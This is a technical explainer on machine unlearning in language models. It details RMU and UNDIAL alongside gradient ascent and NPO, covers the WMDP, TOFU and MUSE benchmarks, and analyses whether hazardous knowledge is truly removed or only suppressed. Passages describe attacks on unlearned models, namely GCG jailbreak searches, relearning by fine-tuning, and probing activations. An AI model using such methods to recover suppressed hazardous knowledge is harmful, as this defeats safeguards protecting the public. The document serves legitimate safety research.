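# Unlearning in language models by redirecting activations (RMU) and by self-distillation on adjusted logits (UNDIAL)

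## What unlearning is asked to do, and where a model can be changed

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained AI model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Researchers began working on it around 2016 to honour the European "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a company to erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers later extended it to copyrighted text and to knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

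Unlearning is hard because a large language model keeps what it learned in billions of numbers, its weights, which training adjusted together. Nobody can cleanly pick out the weights that hold a given fact and delete them the way an operator can delete a database record kept in a known place.

Two families of methods try to work around this. One disturbs the model's internal activity whenever it processes the unwanted material. The best-known example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The other changes the scores the model gives to possible next words. One example is unlearning via self-distillation on adjusted logits (UNDIAL), which Dong, Lin and colleagues introduced in *UNDIAL* (2024). Following a single prediction through a model shows where each method acts.

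### From a token to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The model first looks up a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for each token in a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately.

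Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something to add to it, so the vector is a running total, and researchers call that running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation of layer ℓ for that token. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a large matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column yields one number, the logit, which is the raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

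$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax would give them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Subtracting 4 from the logit of "Paris" alone would lower its probability to about 11% and raise that of "Lyon" to about 79%, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

Ordinary training compares these probabilities with real text. The prediction loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower this loss.

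### What the model should lose, and what it should keep

An unlearning method normally takes two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set represents the knowledge and abilities it should keep.

In the strict definition, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026) use in *Position*, the forget set F is part of the original training set D, and the retain set is the rest of D. Exact unlearning means that the unlearned model follows the same probability distribution as a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. (The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights.) Approximate unlearning requires only that the unlearned model's distribution be within some tolerance of the retrained model's, under whatever measure of distance the researcher picks.

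By that standard, a lower score on the forget set is not always better. A model that never read an article may still guess some of its contents. An unlearned model that refuses every question on the subject scores lower than the retrained model would, and is therefore a worse match for it.

Retraining a large model for each request costs far too much, so benchmark designers build the comparison at small scale. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each with GPT-4's help, and fine-tuned (briefly trained further) existing models on these pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the reference is a model that never trained on those authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data.

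*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and again compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It tests six properties. The data's owner wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or show signs of having trained on it. The company running the model wants unlearning to leave other abilities intact and to handle large forget sets and successive requests.

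Safety requests fit this scheme badly because no list of training documents contains "knowledge useful for a biological attack" and nothing else. Li and colleagues therefore built a test of the knowledge itself, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry cover topics that are close to the dangerous material or lead up to it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To check what a model has kept, they use MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 15,908 four-option questions across 57 subjects, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020).

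In this setting the forget set is only a stand-in for the knowledge to be removed. For biology, it is a collection of research papers from PubMed, and the retain set is text from Wikipedia. Because there is no retrained model to compare with, success means a WMDP score near 25% and an MMLU score close to the original. Yoon and colleagues object that this measures the suppression of a capability, which should not be called unlearning. The term is probably too widespread to change, but they are right that a low WMDP score cannot establish that a model matches one that never read the papers.

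The retrained model is also a doubtful target for someone worried about weapons, because matching it would satisfy a deletion request without guaranteeing safety. It is usually called the "gold standard", a term Bogen and colleagues put in quotation marks. Models generalise, so a model could produce something very like Spiderman even after its developers removed every copyrighted picture of him from the training data. A dangerous capability could likewise re-emerge from the harmless chemistry and biology that remain.

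### Running training in reverse

Most methods that fine-tune a model to forget minimise a loss with two terms, which Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set the balance between forgetting and keeping. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

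Gradient ascent, the simplest choice, raises the prediction loss on the forget set, on the reasoning that if lowering this loss put the knowledge in, raising it should roughly take the knowledge out. Ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss has no ceiling. The loss, −log p, is 0.7 when the model gives the true token a probability of one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient at nearly full strength. They call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model drifts away from its starting point until it outputs gibberish. When they used gradient ascent to forget 1% of TOFU, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth training step and then got rapidly worse. The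 best stopping point varied between tasks, with no pattern they could find.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), their remedy, adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected ones, which are the answers in the forget set. Its gradient is that of ascent multiplied by a weight for each example,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

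where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. At the start the two probabilities are equal and W is 1. Take an answer of fifty tokens, with β at 0.1, and let each token become 2.7 times less likely. W is then about 0.013, and the example has almost stopped pulling. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple logistic model that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, and only with its logarithm under NPO. On the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tried that came statistically close to the retrained model while keeping most of the model's general ability.

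NPO drifts more slowly than gradient ascent, but it still drifts. When Dong and colleagues ran both methods on MUSE, NPO at first forgot nothing, then forgot briefly, then collapsed as ascent had. They argue that this happens because neither method has a target to converge to. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a related gap in ascent, which makes the old answer less likely without specifying what the model should output instead.

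### Intervening at another point

RMU and UNDIAL both supply a target, though at different places in the computation.

RMU computes its loss on the activations at one chosen intermediate layer. On forget-set text, it trains the model to move these activations towards a fixed vector unrelated to the text. On retain-set text, it trains the model to keep them unchanged. When the model processes forget-set text, the later layers then receive vectors they cannot use, and its answers become incoherent. Because the forget term measures the distance to a fixed vector, it cannot fall below zero, and it stops changing the model once the activations reach that vector.

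UNDIAL measures its loss at the model's output. It takes the model's own logits on the forget-set text, lowers the logit of the token to be forgotten, and applies softmax to get a complete probability distribution. The model then trains until its predictions match this distribution. This is self-distillation, because the target is made from the model's own earlier predictions. The target stays fixed, so training has an end point.

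Where a method changes the model affects what it targets. RMU's forget term treats every token in a forget-set document alike, regardless of which word comes next. That suits a request to forget a whole field given a sample of its literature. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training to see whether the forgetting would generalise. UNDIAL lowers the logits of particular words in particular contexts, which better suits a request to forget a memorised passage or a person's address.

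The choice also affects which weights change. Li and colleagues found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough, which saves memory but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". A loss at the output can reach every layer, but training may not alter the weights where the knowledge is stored.

Some methods adjust a model's logits without changing its weights. One approach that Ren and colleagues describe trains a separate assistant model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's logits from the main model's during generation. Anyone who has the main model's weights can leave out the subtraction. UNDIAL does its subtraction before training, and training then builds the effect into the weights.

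### Three goals under one name

"The model has forgotten" can mean that the model no longer outputs the knowledge, that the model no longer contains it, or that nobody can easily bring it back. In practice, these don't always occur together, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Stopping a model from outputting something is the easiest goal to achieve, and the easiest to test, because one only has to ask the model. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" passes the test even though its knowledge is unchanged. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this behavioural suppression, meaning that the output is blocked but the influence behind it may be recoverable. The effect can be shallow even without trained refusals. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment on TOFU in which a model put through gradient ascent answered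 the full questions wrongly but answered correctly when given only part of the question.

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to learn whether it still contains a piece of knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct WMDP answer from the activations. After RMU, the probes did only slightly better than chance. This counts in RMU's favour, but other methods might still recover knowledge that a linear probe can't. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used a more elaborate tool to pick features out of activations, and found that most approximate unlearning methods leave the information recoverable in the middle layers, even when the model's outputs pass tests for unlearning.

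No unlearning method can make it impossible for knowledge to return, because a person with the right textbook can teach its contents to a model that never held them. If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge with much less relearning (further training) than such a model would need to learn it, some of it was still there. Ren and colleagues report that knowledge often does come back, sometimes after training on text that does not contain it.

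They also sort methods by what their designers intended, with ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression. These categories help show what a method was meant to do, but they are a poor guide to results, since their own review finds no direct evidence that ascent removes anything. A regulator enforcing a deletion request may need removal, while a company that wants its chatbot to stop giving out dangerous instructions may be content with suppression if it is robust.

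The word "robust" also has two meanings. When Dong and colleagues call UNDIAL robust, they mean that training ends in a usable model across different settings, sizes of forget set and sequences of requests. This is training stability, which the MUSE tests for large forget sets and repeated requests also measure. Most safety papers, including Xu and colleagues, use "robust" to mean that the knowledge stays inaccessible when someone tries to get it back, which is resistance to recovery. A method can train smoothly every time and still produce a model that regains the knowledge after a few minutes of fine-tuning, so evidence of training stability does not show resistance to recovery.

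### Served models and public weights

How much resistance a model needs depends on what outsiders can do with it.

If a company serves the model through an interface, users send text and get text back, perhaps with some logits, but they cannot read activations or edit weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for this case, and they leave fine-tuning after unlearning outside their threat model (the list of attacks a defence has to withstand). They reason that a provider who lets customers fine-tune a model can run the unlearning afterwards, just before serving the result. That works only if the provider repeats the unlearning each time. Li and colleagues also suggest that the provider keep the original model for approved users such as virologists and security researchers, who would otherwise lose knowledge they need for defence.

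If the weights are public, all of those limits disappear. Anyone can download the model, inspect every layer, and train it on whatever they like, and the developer cannot recall it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks three levels of unlearning by the adversaries they would resist. The lowest, behavioural suppression, holds against people who can only send ordinary prompts. The next weakens the knowledge in the model's internal representations. Only the highest, true forgetting, would hold against someone with the weights, and the survey describes it as an open challenge.

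Li and colleagues make a more limited claim for RMU. They argue that unlearning before release stops people from misusing an unmodified public model, but they say explicitly that it does not address relearning.

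## Running Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU)

RMU is a simplified version of Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. CUT steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. Further tests convinced them that CUT worked because it made the activation vectors longer, not because of the direction it steered them in. They replaced the novice direction with a random one, kept the increased length, and found that the method performed equally well. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

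RMU uses two copies of the model. The frozen copy keeps the original weights, while the updated copy starts out identical and is trained. The user also chooses a layer ℓ, a steering coefficient c and a weight α for the retain loss.

### The procedure

Before training, the program draws a vector with the same dimension as the activations, sampling each entry uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides this vector by its length to get the unit vector u. The target vector is c·u, which stays fixed for the whole run.

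Each training step then takes some text from the forget set and some from the retain set. The updated copy processes the forget-set text up to layer ℓ, and the forget loss is the average squared distance between its activations there and the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

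Here t runs over the tokens of a text x, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in it, and h(t) is the activation of layer ℓ for token t. Both copies process the retain-set text, and the retain loss measures how far the updated copy's activations have moved from the frozen copy's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain set}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(t) - h_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

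The program adds the two as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

and adjusts the weights to lower the total. Neither loss involves a logit or a correct next word, so in principle the program need not run the layers above ℓ at all.

Li and colleagues update only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. They change only the feed-forward parts of these layers because they believe those parts hold the model's knowledge. To remove two subjects, they alternate between one update on biology and one on cybersecurity.

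### A worked example

Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but an invented model whose activations hold only two is enough to show what the losses do. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 20, so the target is (12, 16). Suppose two tokens from different forget-set texts have activations (4, −3) and (−2, 5). Their losses are

$$(4-12)^2 + (-3-16)^2 = 64 + 361 = 425$$

$$(-2-12)^2 + (5-16)^2 = 196 + 121 = 317$$

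*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the gradient of the forget loss for a single activation as proportional to h − c·u. A gradient step on the activation therefore moves it straight towards the target c·u, and moves it more the further away it is. If one step covers a tenth of the distance, the two activations move to (4.8, −1.1) and (−0.6, 6.1), and the distance between them shrinks from 10 to 9. In practice, training changes weights that many tokens share, so the paths are less direct. If both activations reach (12, 16), the later layers receive the same vector for both tokens, so the model has to respond to them in the same way.

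The forget loss falls when the average activation moves toward the target, and also when all the activations collapse onto a single point. *Forget What Comes Next* separates these two effects. In the example, the average activation is (1, 1), whose squared distance from the target is 346. Each of the two activations is at a squared distance of 25 from that average. The mean loss is therefore 346 + 25 = 371.

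Only the collapse destroys information. Suppose training simply added (11, 15) to both activations, taking them to (15, 12) and (9, 20). The loss would fall from 371 to 25, a drop of 93%, but the difference between the two activations would not change. The later layers might fail to use such unfamiliar vectors, and the model would then answer badly, but subtracting (11, 15) would restore the original activations. A large fall in the forget loss is therefore weak evidence that training has removed the knowledge from the model.

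The retain loss penalizes moving a harmless token's activation away from its original value. Suppose a harmless token has an original activation of (4, −2), close to that of the first forget-set token, and a change in the weights moves both activations by the same amount. A step that takes the forget-set token a tenth of the way to the target moves each of them by (0.8, 1.9). The forget loss for that token falls by about 81, from 425 to about 344, while the retain loss rises from 0 to 4.25. The retain loss is multiplied by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for one of their models. At that value the penalty is 5,100, much larger than the drop in the forget loss.

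If the activations on forget-set and retain-set text could only move together, the total loss would be lowest when they had moved 1/(1 + α) of the way to the target, which is less than a thousandth. Training can make progress only through weight changes that alter activations on forget-set text but not on retain-set text. How well RMU works thus depends on how easily the three layers can separate the two kinds of text.

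### How random the direction is

RMU draws the entries of u between 0 and 1, so none of them is negative, which makes the direction much less random than it sounds.

Take two vectors a and b drawn in this way, with d entries each. An entry is 1/2 on average and its square is 1/3 on average. The product of two independent entries is 1/4 on average. When d is large, the sums come close to their averages, so the cosine of the angle between the vectors is

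$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} \approx \frac{d/4}{d/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Dividing each vector by its length doesn't change the angle between them. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between two of them will almost always fall between 0.735 and 0.765, an angle of about 41 degrees. If the entries were equally likely to be positive or negative, the products in their dot product would mostly cancel, and the vectors would be nearly perpendicular. Instead, almost every u lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are all equal.

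This makes little difference in a run with one target, since RMU needs only a fixed vector unrelated to the text. It matters more when someone uses several vectors and expects them to be unrelated to each other. For example, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) includes a variant, RMU-Split, that divides the forget set into parts and gives each part its own random vector. If RMU-Split draws these vectors the way RMU draws u, they all point in broadly the same direction.

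The shared direction also bears on whether u has to stay fixed. Dang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond forgetting* with RAd, a related method that also misdirects activations with a random vector. With one vector throughout, RAd lowered the WMDP score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, from 54.4% to 26.5%, but it failed to unlearn when they drew a new vector at every step. They attribute the failure to successive steps pushing the activations in perpendicular directions and undoing each other. RMU's draws are far from perpendicular, and their average still has 87% of the length of a single draw, so redrawing u would probably do less harm in RMU. There is still no reason to redraw it, since keeping u fixed takes no extra work.

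### Which texts to forget and which to keep

Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the papers used to write WMDP's biology questions. For the cybersecurity set, they searched GitHub with terms such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "evading detection". They had Mixtral-8x7B, another language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed instructions on offensive hacking, and kept passages that scored 9 or more. The data released in the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection has about 24,500 entries in the biology forget set and about 1,000 in the cybersecurity one.

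Choosing the retain set was less straightforward. The obvious choice is harmless text from the same field, so that the model learns the boundary between hazardous and harmless material. Li and colleagues collected such text for both fields. For biology, they used papers from other areas of the subject, excluding any that were in the forget set or contained keywords from the hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, they used GitHub passages on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development.

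They used neither, because RMU did better with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. They explain that a retain set too close to the forget set makes the model relearn what it is supposed to forget. "Relearn" is a slightly odd word here, because the retain loss holds activations where they were and never trains the model to predict the text. The arithmetic above suggests a simpler explanation, which is that when a harmless paper and a hazardous one produce similar activations, a large α keeps both in place.

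Wikitext contains little that would train the three layers to distinguish ordinary virology from dangerous virology, so RMU also damages the model's harmless knowledge of virology and computer security. Li and colleagues released the unused retain sets, hoping that a later method could make better use of them.

RMU also works poorly when the text to forget and the text to keep are nearly identical in form. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, tried to make Llama-3-8B forget particular email addresses, web addresses and invented social security numbers while keeping others of the same kind. They scored each method from 0 to 100, combining how well it hid the chosen strings with how many of the others survived. RMU scored 17 on email addresses, 13 on web addresses and 16 on social security numbers. Their own method, which edits the weights that promote particular tokens, scored 62,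 44 and 90.

RMU barely hid the email addresses it was meant to remove, and the model could reproduce only a third of the ones it should have kept. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a check on general knowledge would not have revealed the damage. The experiment suits REVS better than RMU, because Ashuach and colleagues had every method suppress the two rarest tokens in each string, and RMU cannot target specific tokens.

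### Settings

Li and colleagues tuned RMU separately for three models: Zephyr-7B, the larger Yi-34B, and Mixtral-8x7B. They tried every layer from the third to the last, with 150, 300 or 500 updates, and settled on these values:

| Model | Layer ℓ | Steering coefficient c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

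*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the remaining training settings for RMU at layer 7 with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200. It adjusts the weights with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. It runs 500 updates on batches of four texts, cut off at 500 tokens for biology and 768 for cybersecurity. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses the same layer, coefficient and batch size but runs at most 150 updates.

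The runs are short. At four texts per update, 150 updates cover at most 600 forget-set texts and 500 updates cover at most 2,000, out of more than 25,000 available. Evidently, RMU can disrupt the model's answers about a field without training on most of that field's literature. This fits how the method works, since it trains three layers to produce a fixed vector when the input is a certain kind of text.

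Other papers use very different values. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports a coefficient of 20, a retain weight of 90 and batches of eight, again updating layers 5 to 7. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* applied RMU to MMLU subjects with a coefficient of 10 and weighted the retain loss only eight times as heavily as the forget loss. The balance between the two losses thus varies by a factor of 200 across published work. A value of α from one paper is a poor guide for a different model, layer or c, because the size of the forget loss depends on the distance between the activations and the target.

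RMU will probably need a new search for settings on each new model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tuned RMU for Llama-3-8B and found that most combinations of settings either left the model unchanged or badly damaged it. The search settled on layer 3 and 250 batches. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) traced one cause of failure to a target vector shorter than the activations that RMU steers toward it. The paper proposed Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length based on the activations.

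The length of the activations is also useful to watch during training. On Yi-34B, Li and colleagues saw it rise sharply on the biology and cybersecurity forget sets after about 200 updates. It stayed close to its original value on the harmless biology and computing texts, even though those texts were not used in training.

### The first results

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training towards random answers. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and match them on the retain set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

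The researchers used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but not chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They tested the models on WMDP and MMLU, which are scored by the percentage of correct answers, and on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
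|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
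| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

Guessing scores 25%, so the fairest comparison is of the margin above that. RMU cut this margin by between 79% and 89% across the three models and two subjects, while lowering MMLU scores by one or two points. The other methods were worse at both removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability. LLMU barely reduced the hazardous knowledge and left a model with the lowest possible conversation score.

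The scores after RMU are near chance but still above it. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so a model guessing at random would score within about 2.4 points of 25% 95 times out of 100. All three models scored well above that range. Some of the excess may come from questions whose wording gives the answer away, but the models probably also kept some usable knowledge.

The chemistry scores serve as a rough control. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on chemistry both before and after RMU, while Mixtral fell by half a point and Yi-34B by about three points, so RMU had not simply ruined the models' ability to answer difficult multiple-choice science questions.

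The comparison with the older methods deserves less weight than the before-and-after figures. SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to text. Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB may have done poorly because it needs most of the training examples that contain the unwanted knowledge, which nobody has in this setting. They did not test negative preference optimization (NPO).

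With textbooks as the forget sets, RMU also lowered Zephyr-7B's scores on school and university subjects, from 60.2% to 27.3% on economics, from 56.7% to 27.8% on law and from 38.8% to 27.0% on physics. So RMU can suppress more than weapons-related material. But forgetting law also lowered the model's score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. The overall MMLU score fell by only about four points, because jurisprudence is a small part of it.

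The Center for AI Safety published the unlearned Zephyr model as *Zephyr RMU*, and several later studies examine that model rather than training their own.

### Testing whether the knowledge was still there

Li and colleagues ran three more tests of whether the knowledge could still be recovered and whether the forgetting extended beyond the WMDP questions.

They trained the linear probes at every layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. They concluded from the near-chance accuracy that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

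That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. With ℓ at 7, RMU leaves the first four layers of Zephyr-7B unchanged, so a probe on those layers reads the same activations before and after unlearning. A low score there shows that a linear probe cannot read the answer that early in the network, but it gives no information about what RMU removed. Low scores in the later layers do show that the answer is no longer easy to extract. But the training set, half of the biology questions, has only about 640 examples, which is not many for a probe on activations with thousands of entries. A better-trained or more flexible probe might have recovered more answers.

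They also attacked Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. They tested one question on biology and one on cybersecurity. GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor. Two questions and one kind of attack are not enough to establish that the model resists attacks in general.

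The last test used 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld from the public benchmark because they contained sensitive information. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these private questions too, and the model scored similarly on the private and public sets both before and after unlearning. This suggests that RMU suppressed more than the kind of knowledge covered by the milder public questions.

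This is good evidence that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that RMU generalises far beyond its training text. That is because the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones, and the forget set included the papers that the public questions were based on. With only 122 questions, a score could also easily be several points off by chance.

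Li and colleagues gave differing accounts of what RMU achieves. In their announcement of CUT, they wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", but in the paper they conceded that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it. The second account fits RMU's loss better, because the loss never refers to the weights that store a fact. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a later analysis of the released Zephyr model, reached a similar conclusion.

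## Choosing the layer, the strength and the target direction in RMU

Li and colleagues chose their layers and steering coefficients by trial and error, ending up with coefficients from 6.5 to 300. Later experiments explain much of that variation and suggest that the target's direction, which Li and colleagues thought unimportant, can change how a model behaves on subjects far from the forget set.

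### Why a successful run leaves the model guessing

In their 2024 analysis of RMU, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang and colleagues ask what the upper layers do once training has succeeded. They assume that every forget-set token then has an activation at layer ℓ of

$$h = c\,u + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for all the layers above ℓ, and W for the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. Near the point c·u, they replace g with a straight-line approximation, which gives

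$$\text{logits} \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \varepsilon$$

Here J is the Jacobian, which measures how fast each output of g changes with each input. The first term is the same for every forget-set text, so the text can affect the prediction only through the error ε. If ε follows a normal distribution, so do the logits. Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits become noisy and the model loses confidence, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

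The approximation is reasonable because ε is small, but the formula does not establish that the model will have low confidence. The fixed logits W g(c·u) might strongly favour one token, and the model would then repeat that token with confidence. Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger c makes the logits more random, since the variance of c·u grows with c². But that variance is across possible draws of u, and RMU draws u only once, so the variance adds no randomness to a single model's predictions.

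To test the idea, Dang and colleagues recorded the highest logit at each of 30 generated tokens for 3,260 WMDP questions. These values spread widely in the original Zephyr-7B. After RMU they clustered around a lower value in a roughly bell-shaped curve, as a constant plus noise would. But the highest logit is only a rough measure of confidence, because softmax depends on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

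The same assumption may explain why RMU resists GCG, an automated search for strings that make a model answer. GCG chooses replacement tokens by calculating how each change to the prompt would affect the model's output. If the activation stays near c·u whatever the prompt contains, the calculated effects are close to zero and can't guide the search. This protects only against attackers who manipulate the prompt and rely on those calculations.

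### When the target is too short

Dang and colleagues then ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, keeping c at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 upwards. In the early layers, activations on forget-set text were initially shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards that value. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length barely changed during training, and the forget loss did not converge.

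A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an activation has length 2 and is perpendicular to u. Its squared distance from a target c·u of length 6.5 is 2² + 6.5² = 46.25. If training adds c·u to the activation, the squared distance falls to 4, so a shift that could be the same for every token removes 91% of the loss. If the activation instead has length 60, the same shift lowers the squared distance from about 3,642 to 3,600, a reduction of about 1%. To reduce the loss further, training would have to cancel the activation itself. That is much harder than adding one vector to every activation, because activations differ from token to token and RMU changes only three layers.

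Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tried the shortest possible target, the zero vector. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell only from 54.8% to 53.9%. Pulling activations towards a shorter vector evidently produces little unlearning, at least with the heavy retain weight in these experiments.

The coefficient c may need to be much larger at deeper layers. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues tuned their related method RAd at three layers of Zephyr-7B and settled on coefficients of 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. The coefficient of 300 that Li and colleagues used at layer 15 of Yi-34B looks less strange beside these figures. Anyone choosing c can first measure the length of the activations on forget-set text, which takes one pass through the frozen model.

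Dang and colleagues found that, at layer 7, a larger coefficient c lowered the WMDP score faster and further, but also substantially lowered the MMLU score.

They tried to derive the best coefficient as well, and this part of their theory is much weaker. They look for the c that makes the later layers' output on the target as close as possible to their output on ĥ, the average original activation. Replacing those layers with a Jacobian J gives

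$$c = \frac{(Ju)\cdot J(\hat h - \varepsilon)}{\lVert Ju \rVert^2}$$

This approximation has to hold over the whole distance from the original activation to the target, but a stack of transformer layers is far from linear over that distance. Deriving a claim about the angle between u and the activation from this formula also requires assuming that J leaves angles almost unchanged.

The aim of the derivation is also odd. In the earlier two-dimensional example, u = (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (1, 1). If J leaves vectors unchanged and we ignore ε, the formula gives c = 1.4 and a target of (0.84, 1.12), which is nearly the same as the average. A target so close to the original would disturb the later layers very little, whereas unlearning has to disturb them a lot. Dang and colleagues did observe that activations align more closely with u as c grows, but the Jacobian isn't needed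 to explain this, because pulling a vector towards a longer target along u turns it further towards u.

Their measurements of the effect of noise are more useful. They added a fixed noise vector to the average activation in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and recorded how much the output of each later layer changed relative to its size. This relative change shrank with depth, which is a second reason to expect deeper layers to need a larger disturbance.

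### Letting the activations set the length

Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues propose as a remedy, replaces c with a multiple of the original activation's length. The target becomes

$$\beta\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\rVert\,u$$

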